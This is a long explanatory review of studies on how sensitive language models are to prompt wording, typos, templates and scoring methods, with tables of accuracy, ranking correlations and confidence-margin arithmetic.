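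A change that is harmless in prose can be harmful in code. Word-level edits reduced Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 37% to 1%, and Llama 3.3-70B's from 48% to 2%. The models copied the damage into their programs, writing expressions such as "numbe r", which cannot run. But spacing is part of the meaning of code. Continuing broken code in the same style is a poor choice, but it is a different mistake from changing an answer when the question is paraphrased.

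Users can also make several kinds of mistakes at once. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to MMLU questions for Qwen3-8B, and some pairs lowered accuracy by about 45%, much more than any single change. The effect also depended on the order of the two changes. Adding more typos steadily lowered the accuracy of the two larger open models they tested for this, but extra spaces or line breaks at the ends of the prompt had little consistent effect.

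### Rankings and shares of variance

A change that lowered every model's score equally would not matter to someone choosing between models. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Many of these reorderings may have been small. If two neighbours in a ranking of six swap places, the rank correlation between the old and new orders is 0.94, where 1 means identical orders. Spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91 without few-shot examples. Quotation marks and line breaks disrupted the rankings much more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63, but these kinds of padding also produced the scores below chance. The ranking test did not include the commercial models.

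The prompt accounted for about half of the variance in correctness for most open models, but still more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Harsher changes to the prompts would raise these shares, which also include some randomness because each prompt ran only once.

The prompt's share was largest on MMLU and GPQA, at over half. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, because once most models can answer the questions, their results differ mainly in how robust they are to wording. That is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA is much harder, and guessing may be a better explanation there. A model with no firm answer can switch between right and wrong after almost any change to the prompt.

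### Right answers lost and wrong answers corrected

Paraphrases are the best test of this view because people reword questions far more often than they mistype half the words. In July 2026, Faghih and colleagues reported how 13 models handled paraphrases of open-ended questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500 (a selection of problems from MATH). The newest commercial model was GPT-4.1.

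For each question, they compared the result for the original wording with the most frequent result across all wordings. The table shows how often an originally correct answer became wrong by this measure, and how often an originally incorrect one became right. On TruthfulQA, "wrong" includes declining to answer. The last row is for the same model in thinking mode, where it writes out long reasoning before answering.

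| Model | TruthfulQA: right to wrong | TruthfulQA: wrong to right | GSM8K: right to wrong | GSM8K: wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 13.5% | 1.9% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 11.2% | 14.0% | 2.0% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 21.1% | 8.5% | 10.9% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.7% | 11.9% | 3.2% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 4.4% | 20.0% | 2.5% | 15.9% |

The percentages have different bases, so the columns are not directly comparable. GPT-4.1 got only 58 GSM8K questions wrong in their original wording, and 22.4% of those is 13 questions. On TruthfulQA, it lost about 4% of all questions and gained about 3%.

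Faghih and colleagues point out that paraphrasing a benchmark question often helps a model answer it correctly, which memorisation alone cannot explain. Many benchmark questions have leaked into training data, so a model might recognise the published wording and fail on any other. If that were the whole explanation, paraphrasing would almost always reduce accuracy.

Another objection is that some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, and this is a serious concern for the strongest models. Every model that scored at least 94% on the original GSM8K questions was right under all wordings on only 67% to 74% of them, a suspiciously narrow range for such different models. Human annotators agreed with the automatic check on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs, and each question had about 8.4 paraphrases on average. If the remaining 7.6% of pairs were all faulty and spread at random, about half of the questions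 would have at least one faulty paraphrase, and a perfect model would appear to fail on many of them.

Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with a stricter filter, keeping only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. The share of questions on which the result for the original wording differed from the most common result fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1. For Llama-3 8B it fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. Faulty paraphrases may therefore account for a third to a half of the instability in the two stronger models on this benchmark, but very little of it in the weaker one.

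On SimpleQA, paraphrasing also affected whether models attempted an answer. GPT-4o got 19.8% of the original questions right, but for 31.9% of those, its most frequent result across the paraphrases was no longer correct. The share of all questions it declined to answer rose from 55.8% to 63.6%. It therefore probably declined some of the questions it had originally got right, which does less harm than answering them falsely.

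Faghih and colleagues told models to write several paraphrases of each SimpleQA question before answering, to recover answers that the models had learned but failed to retrieve. Six of the seven models gave more correct answers, but the gains were small, and most of the models also attempted many more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1's results are better evidence that paraphrasing helps retrieval, because its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% and its incorrect answers were almost unchanged.

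### The strongest models of late 2026

None of these results covers the current generation of models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that are easy for people. Each family of four questions has an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or alter an image. More than half of the questions include an image.

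Each model answered every question six times. From these runs, Kelly and colleagues calculated the probability that four runs of one question would all be correct. If c of the six runs were correct, that probability is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying the probabilities for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 runs succeed. This is a severe standard. A single error in the 24 recorded runs lowers a family's score from 1 to one third.

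| Model | One run correct | Four runs of one question all correct | All 16 runs in a family correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Even the best model is not fully consistent on simple questions. But these figures measure prompt sensitivity only indirectly, because a variant may have a different correct answer from the original. A family of variants therefore tests one skill rather than one question. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, which makes failures more common than in everyday use. People are not perfectly consistent either. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right on one attempt, lower than most of the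 leading models.

The repeated runs show how consistent the models' errors were, which the other studies do not. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it got right on some runs and wrong on others. A tester with only one run per question would have mistaken some of that second half for an effect of the variant. Inconsistent answers may account for less of the shortfall in the other two studies, because they mostly used settings that reduce randomness, while Kelly and colleagues used each company's default settings.

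Randomness between runs hardly affected GPT-6.2 Astra's results. Its chance of getting at least one of four runs right was 97.9%, almost the same as its chance of getting all four right. When it failed a question, it nearly always failed on every run, but it usually answered the other questions in the family correctly. The same was broadly true of other strong models. Among the top twelve, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had errors on only one of the four questions, whereas a model that lacked the skill altogether would have failed several.

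Different models often failed on the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three variants produced 11 wrong answers in 324 runs. Quirks of individual models cannot explain this, so either current models share a weakness or that variant is harder in some way that the reviewers missed. Wording may not be the cause, since variants can also differ in their details or images.

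Models can also be too insensitive to changes in wording. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a puzzle even though a key detail had changed, or accepted a false premise. The rule f(x) = f(T(x)), which requires the same answer after rewording, applies only when the meaning stays the same. A good model must also change its answer when a small change in wording alters the question.

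### Whether reasoning helps

If instability came from careless reading or hasty answers, more reasoning should reduce it. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, deleted words and extra spaces. Without chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, these edits lowered accuracy by 2.79 points, from 92.00% to 89.21%. With chain of thought, they lowered it by 2.38 points, from 93.02% to 90.64%. GPT-5 also rated the written reasoning slightly lower after the edits. The accuracy losses are smaller than those in the earlier table, partly because this analysis left out questions for which the program could not extract an answer.

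In other tests, the benefits were much larger on some tasks. Faghih and colleagues report that turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode raised the share of MATH-500 problems it got right under all wordings from 77% to 94%. But on SimpleQA, the original result differed from the most frequent one on 20.5% of questions with thinking and on 15.0% without it. Kelly and colleagues found a similar contrast when they raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high. Its chance of getting all 16 runs right rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

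One explanation that fits all of these results is that extra reasoning catches slips in calculation or in following a procedure, so it makes answers steadier when those slips cause the variation. It helps much less when the model has misread damaged text, misjudged an image or failed to recall an obscure fact, because the later steps start from the same mistake.

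## The case that scoring methods create much of the sensitivity

Hua and colleagues found that relabelling the options on ARC-Challenge from "A:" to "(1)" completely reversed the ranking of four open models, even though developers train chat models on instructions in many forms, which should make small template changes matter little. They attribute such results mostly to rigid scoring methods, which count a correct answer as wrong when a new template leads the model to give it in an unexpected form.

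### How a correct answer comes to look wrong

The correct answer to the earlier question about carbohydrates is D. One template used by Hua and colleagues asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]", while another ends with "Final answer:". A model might write "I have chosen option D" under the first template and "D" under the second. Anyone who reads the replies would mark both as correct.

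The simplest log-likelihood scoring compares the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token. After "Final answer:", most of the probability goes to the letters, and D might lead with 80%. After the other template, nearly all of it goes to "I", the first word of the requested sentence. The letters share the rest, perhaps 0.02% for B and 0.01% for D, so the scoring method records B as the model's choice. These percentages are hypothetical, but they show how a model can appear to switch from D to B when it would have written D both times.

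Comparing words can cause a similar error. NarrativeQA is a set of questions about novels and film scripts. It is usually scored with F1, which measures the word overlap between the reply and the reference answer. If the reference answer is "50 years", the reply "50 years" scores 1 but "Fifty years" scores only 0.5, because only one of its two words matches.

Real models behave this way. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, told four small chat models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter, then compared the letter ranked highest as the first token with the choice in the written answer. Gemma-7B usually began by repeating "Answer:", so its first token indicated little about its choice. The researchers also added typos to each question in four different ways and computed the entropy of the resulting answers in bits, where 0 means the same answer every time.

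| Model | First token and written answer differ | Accuracy: first token | Accuracy: written answer | Entropy: first token | Entropy: written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Mistral-7B nearly always began with its chosen letter, and scoring its first token gave almost the same results as scoring its written answers. The other three models appeared less accurate and less stable when scored by first token than by written answer. We would expect this pattern if the scoring method causes the apparent instability. *My Answer is C* (2024) also reports that first-token scoring is more sensitive to prompt format.

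The written answers also varied. If three of four answers to a question agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.81 bits, so an average of 0.40 bits would result if about half the questions had one differing answer and the rest had none. The classifier used to read the written answers was right about 99% of the time, so its errors can explain only a little of this variation.

### What happens when a judge marks the answers

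In a study presented in November 2025, Hua and colleagues tested seven models, all now old: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The six benchmarks were ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA (elementary science), GPQA Diamond (a difficult part of GPQA), NarrativeQA, MATH and SimpleQA. Each model answered under twelve prompt templates per benchmark, with greedy decoding. Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged whether each answer matched the key, with instructions to consider only the final choice.

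The most extreme result was for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Random guessing would score 25%, so under the worst template the method captured none of the model's ability. A standard deviation that large within that range also requires several templates near each end, so the scoring seems to have worked for some templates and failed almost completely for others.

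With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The paper's text also gives a range of 0.17 for these scores, which cannot be right, because twelve scores that span 0.17 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.035. The paper's results table confirms the 0.005 figure, so the true range was probably about 0.017.

Hua and colleagues also measured how well model rankings matched between two templates, averaged over all pairs of templates. The log-likelihood results cover only the four open models, so the fairest comparison is with the judge's results for the same four.

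| Benchmark | Log-likelihood or rules | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA (four models) | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | not tested | not tested | 0.81 |

The column for all seven models overstates the benefit of using the judge. On ARC-Challenge, the three commercial models scored 94% to 96% and the four open ones 83% to 90%, and changing the template rarely changes the ranking when gaps are that wide. The ranking of the four open models on GPQA was still unreliable after the judge had removed the marking errors.

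In contrast, a near tie between two models is enough to explain why the average correlation on ARC-Challenge was 0.92 rather than 1. Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B averaged 82.6% and 83.5%, each with a standard deviation of about one point, and the other two models scored clearly higher. If the scores of the two close models vary independently, their order should differ in about 39% of template pairs. Each such swap lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, which gives an average of 0.92.

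The multiple-choice comparison changes both how the model answers and how its answers are marked. Log-likelihood scoring uses the probabilities of the options, whereas the judge reads a written answer, and writing an answer may itself help a model choose the right option. NarrativeQA is a cleaner test because both methods marked written answers. The correlation still rose from 0.59 to 0.87 (0.59 is from the paper's table, but its text has 0.40). Better marking alone can therefore make rankings much steadier.

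Results on MATH were steady under both scoring methods. Hua and colleagues attribute this to careful rules that recognise equivalent expressions, and take it as evidence that a good rule can replace a judge. But the MATH templates also varied unusually little. They differed mainly in short labels such as "Problem" or "Task", and each included solved examples that showed the model how to present its answer. Even a crude rule might have scored such uniform replies well.

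Two older models gave similar results, which suggests that the improvement does not depend on recent advances in models. With the judge, the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. For an early version of Mistral-7B, the standard deviation fell from 3.9 points to 1.0.

Replacing the judge with GPT-4o-mini made little difference on ARC-Challenge, except for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. If both judges saw the same answers, the extra variation came from the judge. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) found that conventional scoring often underestimates models, but that language models make systematic errors when they extract answers. A judge can also be sensitive to the wording of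 its own instructions, and *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that testers need to measure this sensitivity before relying on a judge.

### Steady averages and changing answers

Hua and colleagues checked the judge against human raters, and this check also gives the best evidence on single questions. They sampled 50 questions from each benchmark and took one model's answers under all twelve templates. Three students marked each of the 3,600 answers right or wrong, and a majority vote settled disagreements.

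| Benchmark | Model | Same result under all 12 templates | Kappa between templates | Kappa between people and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% | 0.67 | 0.98 |

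The judge agreed closely with the students except on NarrativeQA, where the students also disagreed with each other most often. This is good evidence that the judge's marks are mostly right.

Hua and colleagues also overstate their case when they take the table as proof that templates have "minimal impact" on whether an answer is correct. On GPQA, nearly half of the questions changed between right and wrong at least once, even though people marked every answer. Much of the 88% on SimpleQA may come from questions that the model always got wrong. Pooling all six benchmarks raised kappa to 0.81, higher than on any single one, but mixing easy and hard benchmarks raises kappa by itself.

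The ARC-Challenge figures show how a tiny standard deviation can coexist with changing answers. Gemma-2's accuracy there was about 90%, so a kappa of 0.765 corresponds to

PSS = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.765) ≈ 0.04

This means that two randomly chosen templates gave different results on about 4% of the questions. The same rate would result if two of the twelve templates disagreed with the other ten on each of the seven questions that changed.

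The full test set has 1,172 questions. If each question changes independently, the expected standard deviation of accuracy is

√(0.042 / (2 × 1172)) ≈ 0.004

Hua and colleagues measured a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points, with either judge. Independent changes on single questions are therefore enough to account for nearly all of the variation in average accuracy. Any two templates would disagree on about 50 questions, but their accuracy scores would usually be within one percentage point of each other. The human sample had only 50 questions, so the PSS could easily be 0.02 or 0.06, but those values would still give standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

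So the judge's small standard deviation is not evidence that single answers are stable. Still, most of Gemma-2's apparent sensitivity in this case came from the scoring. Under log-likelihood scoring, accuracy differed by 65 percentage points between the best and worst templates, so at least 65% of the questions must have changed result. When humans marked the answers, two typical templates disagreed on about 4% of the questions.

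GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a change on a single question affects the average more. If Gemma-2's accuracy was between 30% and 50%, its kappa implies a PSS of about 0.15, and its score would vary by about two points between templates. Small models with similar scores would then often swap ranks, which may be why their ranking stayed unreliable.

Independent changes do not explain the results well for two other models on ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. Their standard deviations under the judge were about 1.0 and 1.1 points. Independent changes could produce that much variation only if success under one template barely predicted success under another, which is hard to believe of models that are right 83% of the time. More likely, some templates made these models slightly better or worse across questions, and this effect remained under the judge.

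More recent evidence suggests that a judge is unnecessary if every prompt asks for the same form of answer. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reworded the prompt for MMLU questions in four ways, kept the answer format fixed, and marked the answers against the key. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Differences in wording accounted for 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score, while differences between questions accounted for most of the rest.

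That 2.7% is not directly comparable with the figure from Romanou and colleagues, who attributed about half of the variance to the prompt for many open models. They divided up the variance of single results, whereas Messing divided up the variance of an average over many questions and several wordings, in which changes on single questions largely cancel out. Romanou and colleagues also made much harsher changes, such as typos in half of the words.

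The templates Hua and colleagues used left the questions unchanged. On SimpleQA, the templates only added a sentence such as "Showcase your insight by addressing the upcoming question" before each question. Faghih and colleagues paraphrased the SimpleQA questions and found that many more results changed. Those questions had no option letters that a scoring method could misread, so the argument about scoring does little to explain that finding.

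### Random variation between runs

*ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark that measures how stable models' reasoning is, reports that improving the prompts and the programs that extract answers corrected systematic errors but did not reduce the variation between repeated runs.

Small models' answers can vary greatly even when a question is repeated word for word. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at several temperatures (the temperature setting controls how randomly a model samples its tokens). At a temperature of 0.7, Llama-3-8B averaged 52.0% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points between runs, but it chose the same letter in at least nine of the ten runs on just 25% of the questions.

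That standard deviation is the same as Gemma-2's across twelve templates. If the researchers had used ten paraphrases instead of ten identical prompts, they would have seen at least as many changed answers and might have blamed the wording for all of them. Llama-3-8B was a base model, not trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version was consistent on 62% of questions, and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B on 96%. Researchers are therefore most likely to mistake chance for an effect of wording when they test small models, which many studies of prompt sensitivity use because they are cheap to run.

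Greedy decoding still leaves the small numerical differences that Barrie and colleagues describe. Some arise because the order in which a computer adds numbers affects how it rounds the total. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that in fast software, this order depends partly on how many requests the software processes together. A prompt may therefore get one answer when it runs alone and another when it runs in a batch with others.

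*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that greedy decoding gave different outputs across twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. More precise arithmetic greatly reduced the differences. In long reasoning, one changed token near the start can alter everything that follows. Messing cites a study in which differences in computing infrastructure alone caused accuracy to vary with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

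In work on evaluation noise, Wang compared the randomness in a model's answers with the noise from the choice of questions. When two models answered the same questions, randomness in the answers was usually larger at common temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the choice of questions added more noise at a temperature of 0.2 and randomness in the answers added more at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

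A comparison of two wordings has the same structure, with one model answering the same questions in both wordings. Question difficulty largely cancels out, leaving the effect of wording mixed with random variation. Averaging several runs of each wording reduces the random variation.

The problem also affects tasks without a correct answer. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance in creative output to differences between repeated runs of the same model and prompt. An evaluator who takes only one sample from each prompt could easily mistake this variation for an effect of wording.

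Some of the changes that Hua and colleagues found may have the same cause, because they collected only one answer per template. Greedy decoding probably kept this share small for Gemma-2's short multiple-choice answers. This cause is harder to rule out on MATH, where a commercial model wrote long solutions on hardware that they did not control. The solved examples in the MATH prompts also changed from template to template, so the changed results on 32% of MATH questions cannot be attributed to wording alone.

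### Prompts that leave the task unclear

Many older tests used very short prompts. For example, a prompt for classifying film reviews might contain only the review, with or without a label such as "Sentiment:" after it. The prompt does not specify that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", so the model may continue the review instead. If another version of the prompt makes the task clearer, it gives the model new information, and the two prompts do not specify quite the same task.

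Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, tested how much of the reported sensitivity comes from minimal prompts. For each of seven datasets, they gathered ten minimal prompts and ten with clear instructions, taking or adapting them from earlier studies and having GPT-4o generate more where they found too few. They tested five small models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20% to 30% between minimal prompts but by only 2% to 3% between prompts with clear instructions. The instructions mainly made accuracy more stable, raising its average by only about 3%.

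The probabilities help explain the difference. With minimal prompts, the answer labels typically had probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-31, and almost always ranked in the lower half of the model's vocabulary. Log-likelihood scoring still counted the most probable label as the model's answer. This is a more extreme form of the error in the "I have chosen option" example, and again the result may be a poor measure of what the model can do.

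Unclear prompts also make the model process the question less well before it produces any answer, and changing the scoring method cannot fix that. Pecher and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict the correct label from the model's internal activity at each layer. On multiple-choice questions, these classifiers were about 10% less accurate on average when the prompt was minimal, and their results varied more between prompts.

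Clear instructions did not always help. On AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic, all the models did worse with clear instructions than with minimal prompts. Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-2-13B did worse on all three text classification datasets, and their results sometimes varied more. Most of these failures involved base models, which may not handle longer instructions well. The study compares very different prompts, so it does not show how these models respond to a small change in a clear prompt.

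Unclear prompts are not a plausible explanation for the changed multiple-choice answers that the students found, because every multiple-choice template from Hua and colleagues told the model to choose an answer and listed the options. Unclear prompts are a better explanation for large effects in older studies of base models and text classification.

A tester also can't detect an unclear prompt just by checking whether the answers vary. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave models programming tasks with important details missing. Inconsistency rose on average, but on 50% to 73% of the unclear tasks in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, all ten programs that a model wrote behaved the same way. The models had consistently interpreted the task one way, often the wrong way. If a rewording led a model to a different interpretation, repeated runs would give a consistent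 answer for each wording, but the two answers would differ. The tester would attribute the whole difference to prompt sensitivity, even though the original request was ambiguous.

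## The case that sensitivity reflects low confidence

Even when people grade the answers, a model gets some questions right under one template and wrong under another, while its results on most questions stay the same. In October 2024, Zhuo and colleagues attributed this difference to the model's confidence and described prompt sensitivity as little more than a reflection of that confidence.

### The ProSA experiment

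Zhuo and colleagues tested this on CommonsenseQA with three models that are now old: Mistral-7B-Instruct, InternLM2-7B-Chat and InternLM2-20B-Chat. Each model saw every question under the same twelve templates as in their other tests. For each template, they recorded the probability of the model's most likely next token. The average of the twelve probabilities is the model's decoding confidence on that question:

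C = (1/12) × Σ P(most likely next token | template i)

They then grouped the questions by S, each question's contribution to PSS, and plotted each group's average confidence. In all three models, average confidence was highest in the least sensitive group.

This result is not true by definition, because a model could be confident under every template and still change its answer. For example, it could give option D a probability of 99% under six templates and option B a probability of 99% under the other six. Its confidence would be 99%, but S would be 0.55, the highest possible value. The bars suggest that such cases are unusual.

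Still, the experiment is weak evidence for so broad a claim. Zhuo and colleagues chart the average for each group but give neither the spread within groups nor a correlation coefficient, so it is unclear how often confident answers changed. They also measured confidence on the same twelve prompts they used to measure sensitivity, and anyone who has run all twelve already knows whether the answer changed. It is more useful to test whether confidence under one prompt predicts the answers under others, which later studies have done but Zhuo and colleagues did not.

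Difficulty could also explain the pattern. A model tends to be confident on easy questions and get them right under every template, but to be less confident on hard questions and get mixed results. Comparing equally difficult questions would usually control for this, but the model's own success rate can't be used to measure difficulty here. S depends only on how many of the twelve answers are right, so questions with the same success rate always have the same S. Difficulty would have to be measured another way, such as by the success rate of people or other models.

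A smaller problem, familiar from log-likelihood scoring, is that when a template doesn't ask for an answer letter, the most likely next token may only be the start of a sentence. Its probability then doesn't measure the model's confidence in its chosen option.

### Why a large margin protects an answer

A better argument than the bars for the link between sensitivity and low confidence uses the margin, which is the top option's logit minus the runner-up's. Under greedy decoding, a rewording changes the answer only if another option's logit exceeds that of the original top option. If a new wording raises every option's logit by the same amount, the margin and the answer stay the same.

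Suppose rewording a question moves no option's logit by more than e. The top option's logit can fall by at most e and another option's can rise by at most e, so the margin between them can shrink by at most 2e. If the top option's original margin over the runner-up was larger than 2e, the answer stays the same.

In the carbohydrate example, D's margin was 0.2, so the guarantee covers only rewordings that move each logit by less than 0.1. When D started at 6, its margin was 3.0, so the guarantee covers shifts of less than 1.5.

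Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FragileFlow*, apply the same arithmetic to small changes in a model's weights instead of its prompt. They call correct answers with a small margin "correct-but-fragile" and train models to give fewer of them.

With only two options, confidence and margin carry the same information. If the leader has probability p and a margin of m, then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) and m = ln(p / (1 − p))

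With more than two options, a less confident model can have a larger margin. A model that splits its probability 50%, 48%, 1% and 1% has a margin of only 0.04. A model that splits it 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% is less confident, but its margin is 0.69, so it would take a much larger shift for any other option to overtake its top answer. The margin is therefore a better guide to robustness than the top probability that Zhuo and colleagues used. Very high confidence does ensure a large margin, because little probability is left for the other options. At 95%, the margin is at least 2.94 however many options there are.

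### How often an answer changes

The guarantee covers the worst case, in which the leading option falls and its closest rival rises, each by the full amount. Most rewordings have a smaller effect. A simple model gives a rough idea of how often rewording changes the answer. In this model, a question has two options, and each rewording changes the margin by a random amount, normally distributed around zero. The shift size in the table is the standard deviation of that change.

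| Confidence under the original prompt | Margin in logits | Answer changes at shift size 1 | Answer changes at shift size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 34% | 45% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 8% | 32% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.2% | 16% |
| 99% | 4.60 | under 0.001% | 6% |

Within each column, more confident answers change less often, which matches what Zhuo and colleagues found. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in six models that answered altered French questions. Their answers changed from right to wrong most often where the top two probabilities were closest.

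The pattern does not hold across columns. An answer with 95% confidence changes twice as often at shift size 3 as an answer with 80% confidence does at shift size 1. Confidence alone therefore cannot show whether an answer is robust, because the size of the shift matters as much as the size of the margin. A model may be confident on two questions but robust on only one, if the other contains a phrase that the model interprets differently when the question is reworded.

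The choice of a normal distribution is only for convenience. Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, assume a logistic distribution instead, which has a similar bell shape with heavier tails. If its centre is 0 and its scale is s, the share of rewordings that keep the answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−m/s))

When s is 1, this formula is the same as the formula for p, so the share of rewordings that keep the answer equals the model's confidence. For example, 5% of rewordings change an answer with 95% confidence, and 40% change an answer with 60% confidence. A logistic distribution with a scale of 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.8, which lies between the two columns of the table.

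Yang and colleagues wanted to estimate the confidence of commercial models that do not reveal their probabilities. Their method rewords a question several times and counts how often the answer stays the same. For questions with two options, they prove that this share equals the model's confidence if the shifts caused by rewording follow a logistic distribution of a certain scale. They measured the shifts for Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge questions that the model had rewritten in a wordier style, and found a roughly logistic distribution. But they say the scale is unknown in general. At a scale of 3, an answer with 95% confidence would change under 27% of rewordings, rather than the 5% expected if the share equalled confidence.

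The proof uses the confidence computed from the average of the model's internal states over all the rewordings, not the confidence on the original prompt. The two can differ a lot if rewording shifts the model mostly in one direction. Mistral-7B got 74% of the original ARC-Challenge questions right, but its most common answer across the wordier versions was right on only 60%. Yang and colleagues suspect that some rewrites destroyed the meaning of the question. Whatever the reason, the shifts in that test cannot have been centred on the original prompts. Averaging confidence over several templates, as Zhuo and colleagues did, partly avoids this problem, but it no longer allows predictions from a single prompt.

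For the same reason, confidence is a poor way to compare different models. Suppose one model has a margin of 0.98 and shifts of size 1. A second model is identical except that all its logits are three times as large, so its margin is 2.94 and its shifts have size 3. Both change their answer under 16% of rewordings, yet the first model's confidence is 73% and the second's is 95%. Zhuo and colleagues also warn against comparing confidence between models, but they attribute the problem to differences in the models and their vocabularies.

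### What determines the size of the shift

If robustness depends on both the margin and the shift, then to explain prompt sensitivity we have to explain why some rewordings move the logits further than others. Liu and Chu approach this with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function by a straight line near one point.

Let h₀ and h₁ be the model's hidden states for two equivalent prompts at some layer, that is, the lists of numbers that represent the prompts there. Let y be the token for the correct answer. The gradient g is the direction in which the log-probability of y rises fastest from h₀, and its length |g| is the rate of that rise. Then

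ln P(y | h₁) − ln P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

The product on the right depends on how far apart the two states are, how steep the function is, and whether the move from h₀ to h₁ points along the gradient or across it. Liu and Chu then use the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to remove the direction:

|ln P(y | h₁) − ln P(y | h₀)| ≤ |g| × |h₁ − h₀|

The left side reaches the limit only if the move points exactly along or against the gradient. If |g| is 0.1 and the states are 20 apart, the limit is 2. A move at 60 degrees to the gradient would change the log-probability by only 1, and a move at right angles would not change it at all. In a space with 3,000 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so the change would typically be about a fiftieth of the limit. We can therefore infer little from the limit about a particular rewording unless we know something about its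 direction.

The direction in which a hidden state moves matters in practice too. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* describes an experiment on 72 rewrites that had led Qwen3-32B to a wrong answer. Moving a late hidden state halfway back towards its value for the original prompt restored the right answer in 51% of cases. Random moves of the same length restored it in only 3%.

Liu and Chu measured the gradient and the distance in eleven models, using the twelve ProSA templates. In Llama3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from close to 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient became less steep across the layers, but not enough to offset the growing distance, so the limit rose. The limit trended upward in every model they tested.

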